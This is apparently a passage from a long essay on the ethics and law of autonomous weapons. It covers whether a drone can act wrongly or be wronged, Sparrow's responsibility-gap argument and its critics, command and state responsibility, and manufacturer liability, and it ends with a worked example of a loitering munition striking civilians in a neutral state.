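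### What would have to be true of a machine

Walzer's argument does not apply to drones. It depends on soldiers who risk their lives, act under pressure and have not chosen the war. A drone has no life to lose and does not need to be coerced. Any permission to attack belongs to the people who send it. The legal scholar Paul Kahn pointed out in 2002 that the argument is weaker even for them, because a pilot on another continent kills people who pose no threat to him.

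McMahan's argument could in principle apply to a machine, but only if the machine could act wrongly. It would have to be able to judge whether its side's cause was just, have enough reliable evidence to do so, and be able to act on that judgment. Being able to choose between courses of action is not enough, since a chess program can choose between moves without being capable of wrongdoing.

It would be hard to give even much better software the evidence it needs to judge a war. A column of tanks crossing a river looks the same to a camera whether it is invading a country or liberating one. The difference depends on a history of treaties, threats and earlier attacks, and the machine would get that history mainly from the state that owns it or from an enemy with every reason to deceive it. A human soldier has a similar problem but can read foreign newspapers, talk to prisoners and argue with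 friends.

If a drone cannot do wrong, it has no duty to leave an unjust war, but the people who use it may have that duty. On McMahan's view, the operator should stop flying missions, the engineer should stop preparing them, and the commander should bring the drones home.

A government could also write a withdrawal rule into the software. For example, an exporting state that wants a buyer to use loitering munitions only for self-defence could program them not to attack beyond the buyer's own territory. A drone that turned back at the border would be following a limit that people had chosen. That limit would be crude, since a state may sometimes lawfully strike an invader's bases abroad.

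A machine also has less need to leave than a soldier. Soldiers who refuse unlawful orders but stay may face prison or death, and their presence may support a war they think is wrong. A drone that holds fire can return to base with its warhead safe and wait for inspection. One that left for good would take its warhead out of everyone's control. If a surveillance drone's pictures were guiding unlawful strikes, it could stop sending them without leaving.

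### Could a machine be wronged by being made to fight?

People can wrong a being that is itself incapable of wrongdoing. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to run under German tanks with explosives strapped to their backs. Some panicked and ran back to their own trenches. The army was using animals that could feel fear and pain as disposable parts of a weapon, whereas a loitering munition does the same job without an animal.

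The question is therefore whether a machine has interests, so that things can go well or badly for the machine itself. Many philosophers tie interests to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Others think that having goals and caring about them might be enough. Nothing known about present drones suggests they meet either condition. If a drone's planning software avoids danger, that protects the owner's property and does not show that the drone has interests of its own.

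Future systems are harder to assess. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and other researchers argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly goal-directed in the near future. A machine's own statements would be poor evidence of consciousness, because a language model trained on soldiers' memoirs can write a moving plea to be sent home whether or not it feels anything.

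A machine could have interests without being wronged by military service. Many people think states can be justified in conscripting humans, who certainly have interests. But the usual justifications appeal to what a conscript has as a citizen, such as a vote, the protection of the state and a date of discharge. A machine would have none of these, so if its interests were comparable to a person's, forcing it to fight would be closer to slavery than to conscription.

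Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building a machine that wants to fight. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to designing beings with human-like moral status that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for trivial human purposes, because such beings would not value their own lives as they should. A loitering munition willing to destroy itself would be an example if it had that status. Defending a city is not a trivial purpose, so the objection is weaker in war than in peacetime. Still, the machine's consent would mean little if its makers had designed it to agree.

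In their proposal for robot rules of engagement, Grimal and Pollard imagine future machines capable enough for people to regard them as conscious at first sight. They ask what should happen to one that wrongly disobeys, and say that for an autonomous weapon the "very simple answer" is to reprogram it. That is the right answer for a tool, but if the machine really were conscious, rewriting its mind because it had refused to kill someone would need a justification.

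Sparrow noticed a related problem in 2007. One attraction of robots is that no one dies when they are destroyed. But if they became so much like people that they could bear responsibility, sending them to die would be almost as troubling as sending soldiers. A force that wants to spare lives therefore has a reason not to put such a mind into a weapon, and a small drone does not need one to steer into a truck.

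## Who answers when a drone acts outside its licence

When a drone causes unlawful harm outside its licence, the state that launched it normally owes compensation, even if nobody committed a crime. Whether a commander, operator or engineer is also to blame depends on what that person knew and could have done. Some philosophers argue that nobody would be to blame for harm done by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. They call this a responsibility gap and think it makes such weapons wrong to use.

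### Sparrow's argument of 2007

Robert Sparrow set out the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In his story the aircraft has not made a mistake. It recognises the surrender and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument has five steps:

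1. A force fights justly only if others can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were careless. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict or control the choices of a weapon that learns from experience.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
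4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other plausible candidate, so it is unjust to use the weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, he argues, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the attack and why. Courts also can't deter war crimes without a defendant. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

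The second and third steps depend on how much the weapon decides for itself. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who do not answer for what their grown children do. But he accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and would also be responsible for an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. He therefore excludes the weapons that existed in 2007 from his argument. It also does not clearly apply to a present-day loitering munition that mistakes a bus for a tank.

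Sparrow compares advanced weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control what he does, yet he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks advanced weapons could remain in the same position for a long time.

The comparison with child soldiers can also support the opposite conclusion, because most people blame adults more for sending someone to fight who cannot answer for his actions. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Sparrow could reply that Lubanga's crime was using the children, and that the verdict did not hold anyone responsible for the people they killed.

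In *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, Da Silva (2024) separates the question of whether these gaps exist from the question of whether they matter morally. Most of Sparrow's critics deny that the gap exists.

### Whether the commander has enough control

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the third step. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order.

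Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack lawful targets without further contact. The commander controls whether people in the region face the risk of a mistaken attack, since there would be no patrol without the order, but not whether the drone bombs a particular truck. On a slightly different patrol, it might have bombed another truck or none.

Suppose 2 percent of patrols end in an attack on the wrong people, and each patrol's risk is independent of the others. A commander who orders 50 patrols cannot know which will go wrong, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The commander chose to impose that risk and can explain to the victims' families why it seemed worth taking.

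Someone can be answerable in this way without being to blame. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which a climber and a ranger die. The leader owes an explanation and perhaps an apology, but is not to blame if the risk was reasonable. A commander who ignored bad test results would be to blame, because that is reckless.

Relatives may feel that responsibility for a risk differs from responsibility for a death. Himmelreich responds with the example of a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two prisoners at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he did not control which prisoner died. The comparison is imperfect, since the killer wants someone to die and the commander may be trying to avoid mistakes, but it shows that a person can be responsible for a death without controlling who the victim will be.

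Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues more bluntly that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. "Everything" is too broad if the commander had no way to learn about a danger. If officials hid the error rate from the commander, for example, they deserve most of the blame.

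### Designers, companies and armed forces

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that autonomous weapons create no special gap in responsibility. In his view, if the weapon is not a moral agent, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears blame in proportion to its autonomy, and people may wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight.

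Robillard thinks the weapon is probably not an agent. He regards its software as a set of collective human decisions, morally no different from an office's procedures. In his article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He also thinks talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous because it lets designers and commanders avoid asking whether they were at fault.

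Child soldiers are a difficulty for this argument, since they make genuine decisions but may bear little or no responsibility for them. Robillard can divide the blame between the child and the adults. But Sparrow worries that no one might bear part of the blame if a machine were independent enough to reduce the commander's share but unable to bear any itself. Robillard has not ruled this out for future machines. His first description clearly fits the drones now known to be in service better, because they have no moral understanding.

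A commenter on Robillard's post raised a more practical problem. Even if someone is always responsible in principle, so many people may have contributed a little that nobody can work out whom to blame. *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, an opinion piece, includes even people who accept certain jobs and write certain software among the contributors. An investigator could spend years finding out which of them made a difference.

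One solution is to hold organisations responsible. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that individuals will sometimes escape responsibility and proposes assigning it to groups within the military-industrial complex, or to the complex as a whole. An arms company can pay compensation and change its procedures even if no single employee was at fault.

Taylor was more doubtful in his 2024 paper, finding that the existing accounts of collective responsibility either do not fit these cases or leave many of the problems of a responsibility gap unsolved. For instance, a fine on an arms company might not satisfy a family that wants to know who decided to launch the drone. His doubts are stronger about blame than about compensation, which a family can use whoever pays it.

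### Tracing an attack to someone who understood the weapon

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn the problem into two design requirements. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to both the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the result can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. Someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on does not meet this requirement.

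A jammed drone that keeps searching a valley after refugees arrive fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to a fact that would make its commander stop. The tracing condition can fail even when the communications link works. If it requires one person to understand both the recognition software and the valley, nobody meets it when the engineers know nothing about the valley and the commander does not know when the software fails.

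These conditions allow for a responsibility gap, but only where a force has fielded a weapon that nobody properly understood. The officials who approved the weapon could then answer for that decision. This is the best reply to Sparrow because it traces responsibility to people without assuming that the commander knows everything.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, also insists that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. He adds that refusing to use AI may be wrong too, if it could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians or protected friendly forces. His example is a commander who knowingly chooses a human process because it is more predictable, even though it is slower or worse at telling targets apart than a tightly constrained but less proven AI system.

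### Whether every wrongful death needs someone to blame

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reviews two attacks on Sparrow's first step. In one, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar argues that a woman about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend other people, although nobody will be able to hold her to account for mistakes. The article replies that she could still deserve blame, even if she died before anyone could express it, whereas Sparrow's concern is that nobody would deserve blame for what an autonomous weapon does.

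The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller apply the standards of engineering instead. If engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, and the worst rain in 1,000 years destroys it, nobody is to blame. Similarly, they think a force may use an autonomous weapon if it endangers civilians less than an all-human force would and if the risk is as low as the technology allows.

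The Gradient objects that this standard would not work for human soldiers. However well an army trains them, people still have to ask whether a soldier who shot a prisoner is guilty. The objection matters only for machines that make moral choices as soldiers do, and the article accepts the engineering standard for current and near-future weapons. Even for those weapons, the standard excuses only people who measured the risk and worked to reduce it. A force that never tested its recognition software in fog cannot claim that a strike in fog was an acceptable engineering failure.

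### Punishing a machine

Sparrow considers punishing an intelligent machine by docking its wages, confining it, damaging it or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people took seriously. If investigators later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine they punished. Scrapping a drone by mistake does not wrong the drone. A machine that could suffer in the way Sparrow requires would be a moral person.

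The Gradient article argues that a robot could deserve something like punishment without feeling pain. The robot would need "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong action and its seriousness, then causes the robot to revise the judgment that led to the action. Disabling such a robot could express condemnation and teach other robots not to do the same. The article adds an asterisk and calls this "punishment*" because punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone.

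Correction is still different from punishment. The article admits that engineers could design the robot to revise its judgment as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Disabling it would then teach it nothing more and would serve only to send a message to people, which the army could do instead by explaining the failure and paying the families.

Some writers compare machines with companies, which the law holds responsible although they cannot feel pain. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively argues that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions, as companies may. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* rejects this for machines whose designers fixed the beliefs and desires they act on. It compares such a machine to a covertly manipulated person, and treats groups as an exception because they are made up of people.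 Unlike a company, a drone also has no money of its own, so its owner would have to pay any fine.

People may want to blame machines anyway. In an experiment described in the article, a robot called Robovie told players they had lost a game because they had found only five objects, when they had found at least seven and won. Afterwards, 65 percent of them thought the robot was at least partly accountable. Most believed it was acting on its own, but the experimenters were secretly controlling it. The article takes this as evidence that punishing robots could satisfy people, but it is also evidence that people will blame a machine for what hidden humans did.

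### Command responsibility and what the commander knew

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* suggests that closer attention to legal doctrine could advance the philosophical debate. Criminal law offers two main ways to convict a commander.

A commander who uses a drone to deliberately attack civilians is guilty of a war crime, and the drone is only the weapon. The difficult cases involve mistakes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who knew that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events may meet this test, but one who knew only that a mistake was possible usually does not. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians,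 but negligence could not.

Command responsibility applies to crimes by a commander's subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if three conditions hold:

- The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

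Command responsibility can make a commander liable for a subordinate's crime that the commander should have known about, which is much easier to prove than intent. It doesn't cover the drone's own acts, because the subordinate must have committed a crime and a drone cannot form the intent that a war crime needs. The commander may still be liable for the crimes of the people who programmed or launched the drone, if they were under the commander's control.

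*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. Applied to a drone, the test would be whether the commander could control it, knew how it might fail and took reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the link is lost during the flight, the commander can no longer control the drone, so precautions taken before launch become more important.

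Armed forces more often deal with errors through discipline than through trials. In October 2015 a crewed American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, and said that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Attacks can already end without anyone being found guilty even when the crew is on board, and autonomous weapons could make this more common.

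### When the state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of them as customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not generally require proof that anyone acted intentionally or carelessly, but a particular obligation may.

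The armed forces are an organ of the state, so the state is responsible for what they do on duty. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for the conduct of an organ or official acting in that capacity, "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". Without this rule, a government could avoid responsibility by issuing strict orders and blaming the soldiers who broke them.

Article 7 does not cover purely private acts. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico, and had him shot when he refused. An arbitral commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their military position and barracks. If they had acted as private individuals, Mexico could probably have avoided responsibility.

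Responsibility depends on the conduct of the people who approve, program and launch a drone. The drone itself is not an organ or an official, so strictly speaking it cannot exceed its authority. If a unit switches a drone into an autonomous mode that the defence ministry has forbidden, the launch is still an act of the state under Article 7. The drone's licence divides authority within the state and its supply chain, but foreign victims do not have to show who exceeded that authority.

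A responsible state must make full reparation, usually by restoring what it took, paying compensation or apologising. This duty is hard to enforce because victims generally cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts for what its armed forces did in a war, and few states accept an international court's authority over all their disputes.

### Suing the manufacturer

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Military equipment is a partial exception in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot's family sued the maker of his helicopter after he drowned because its escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor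 warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

The last condition matters for software. A company may be protected if it tells the Pentagon that its recognition model confuses buses with missile launchers, but may not be if it hides the test results. Sparrow similarly argues that an honest warning moves responsibility from the programmers to those who decide to use the weapon.

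Victims in a war face a further barrier in the United States, where federal law bars claims arising from combat. Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and the companies that supplied the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because of that law and because the companies owed no duty of care to people whom the military treated as enemies. In 1996 the United States paid the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

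The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse". He is broadly right about victims' own claims. Their government can still bring a claim against the attacking state, but it may prefer to avoid a quarrel.

### Crootof's proposal for war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that international law recognise "war torts", and that states pay for serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons even if nobody acted with criminal intent. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. In 2022 she extended the idea to other weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

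The law of state responsibility already requires states to make reparation for unlawful attacks. Crootof's later proposal would add payment for lawful attacks and give individual victims a better way to claim it. The difference is large, because an attack can kill civilians and still be lawful under the rule of proportionality.

The treaty on damage by space objects is a precedent for strict liability, since it requires a launching state to pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under that treaty and other rules, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without anyone having to decide which Soviet engineer had made a mistake.

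Strict liability would also give states a reason to test drones more carefully, since they would pay for every failure. But a rich state might treat compensation as the price of killing civilians. Enemies might submit false claims, and a state that refuses to admit a strike is unlikely to pay for it. These problems would make a war torts system harder to run, but they exist under the current rules too. The risk that money will replace prosecution is more serious, so a good system would keep criminal cases separate from compensation.

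In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed also wants a mechanism for assigning accountability when no individual can fully bear it and forensic evidence is unreliable. Investigators may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage who made the decisive mistake, but they can often tell which state launched it.

### Example: a drone kills people in a neutral state

State A, at war with State B, sends a loitering munition to search a border valley for 20 minutes for missile launchers. Jamming cuts its communications link and disrupts satellite navigation. The drone drifts into neutral State C, its timer fails to end the search, and its software misidentifies a farmer's tanker as a launcher. The drone strikes the tanker, killing four residents.

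State A is responsible. It had no permission to enter State C, and the law of neutrality makes C's territory inviolable. A may plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply with its obligations. The International Law Commission's articles rule out this excuse if the state helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. Jamming is common in modern war, and A sent an armed drone to search near a border, so the excuse would probably fail. If B had deliberately steered the drone into C with false navigation signals, B would also be responsible.

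The American bombing of Switzerland in the Second World War is a close precedent. On 1 April 1944 American bombers lost their way and attacked the Swiss town of Schaffhausen, killing 40 people. Others bombed Zurich by mistake in March 1945. The United States agreed in 1949 to pay about 62 million Swiss francs to settle Swiss claims for wartime damage. A court-martial had acquitted the lead pilot and navigator of the Zurich raid, but the United States could still owe Switzerland compensation.

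If the error was honest, A's commander probably did not commit a war crime. But if the commander had read reports that three drones of the same type had already crossed that border after losing their links, sending a fourth without repairing the timer or moving the search area would be reckless. Even a careful commander should explain to the families why A used the drone so close to their homes.

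The operator is not to blame for jamming that nobody on the crew could prevent. If the operator entered the wrong boundary or skipped a timer check, the army could discipline them for negligence. Investigators would also need to ask whether the display made the mistake easy to miss and whether the crew had enough training.

A programmer who carelessly wrote a timer that stops when satellite navigation fails shares the blame. If the programmer found and reported the fault but a manager shipped the software anyway, the manager shares the blame instead. Neither is likely to face a war crimes charge without intent, but a national court might consider negligence.

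The maker may owe A compensation under their contract. The families would face the military exceptions if they sued in an American court. They might do better in C, because a private company does not usually share a foreign state's immunity, though they would need secret design files to prove a defect. The maker's best defence would be proof that it warned A about the timer and that A accepted the risk.

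### What changes if the drone is an "agent" or a "deserter"

The facts of the example stay the same whatever people call the drone, but each name suggests different arguments.

| Party | If the drone is a weapon | If it is an agent | If it is a deserter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Responsible for the launch by its forces | Still responsible, by analogy with Article 7 | May argue that the drone had left service and acted privately |
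| Commander | Answers for sending it | May face command responsibility, but only if a machine can commit a crime | May argue that effective control had ended |
| Operator | Answers for the settings and checks | May blame the drone's choice | May claim that the drone abandoned its orders |
| Programmer | Answers for careless design | May argue that the drone's choice, not the code, caused the deaths | May argue that no design could prevent betrayal |
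| Maker | Answers for defects, subject to military exceptions | May argue that an independent choice broke the link to the defect | May make the same argument more forcefully |

Calling the drone an "agent" might expose the commander to the lower standard of command responsibility, but it might also help the programmer and the maker avoid blame, because many legal systems treat another person's free and deliberate act as a break in the chain of causation. Neither argument works for the drone in this example, because software that mistakes a tanker for a launcher has not made a free decision to kill a farmer.

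Whether a drone is called an agent also matters to critics of autonomous weapons. In his 2016 article on robots and respect, Sparrow argues that such weapons fail to respect the humanity of the people they attack. He admits that this argument is strongest if the robot itself is regarded as the killer. If the robot is only a tool that commanders use to kill, the objection rests more on social conventions about respectful treatment. Opponents of these weapons may therefore want to call them agents for moral reasons, and a maker may want to do the same for legal reasons.

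"Deserter" is the most misleading of the three names, because almost everyone who might be at fault can use it as a defence. A soldier who deserts and then robs a farm for his own benefit may be acting privately, and his state can argue that it is not responsible. A drone has no private purposes, and it carries the same warhead and runs the same software after it crosses the border, so it cannot stop acting for the state in this way.

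If A announced that its drone had "deserted", this could still affect the investigation. Journalists might ask whether machines are turning against people, and A might not have to explain the timer. Asaro warned that commanders already feel less responsible for systems that are becoming less predictable, and suggesting that the drone had its own motive would encourage that feeling. "The timer failed and the drone kept searching" is a better description, because an investigator can check the timer and find out who tested it.
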